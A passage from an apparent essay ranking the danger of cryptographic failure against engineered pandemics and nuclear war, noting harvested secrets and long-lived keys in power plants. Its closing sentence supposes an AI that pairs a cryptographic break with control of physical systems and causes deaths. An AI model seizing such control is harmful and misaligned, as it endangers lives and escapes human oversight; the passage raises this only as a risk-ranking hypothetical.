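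This argument is strongest for organizations with money and skilled staff. It is much weaker for a power plant with permanent RSA keys in its controllers, and it does not apply to secrets an attacker has already recorded. AI Frontiers also considers a future in which AI breaks the replacements, although there is less evidence for that.

On balance, cryptographic failure should rank below engineered pandemics and nuclear war by number of deaths. It should rank higher among economic and informational dangers, especially for governments, banks and anyone whose secrets must last for decades. The ranking would change if an AI combined a cryptographic break with control of physical systems, but most of the additional deaths would result from what it did with those systems.
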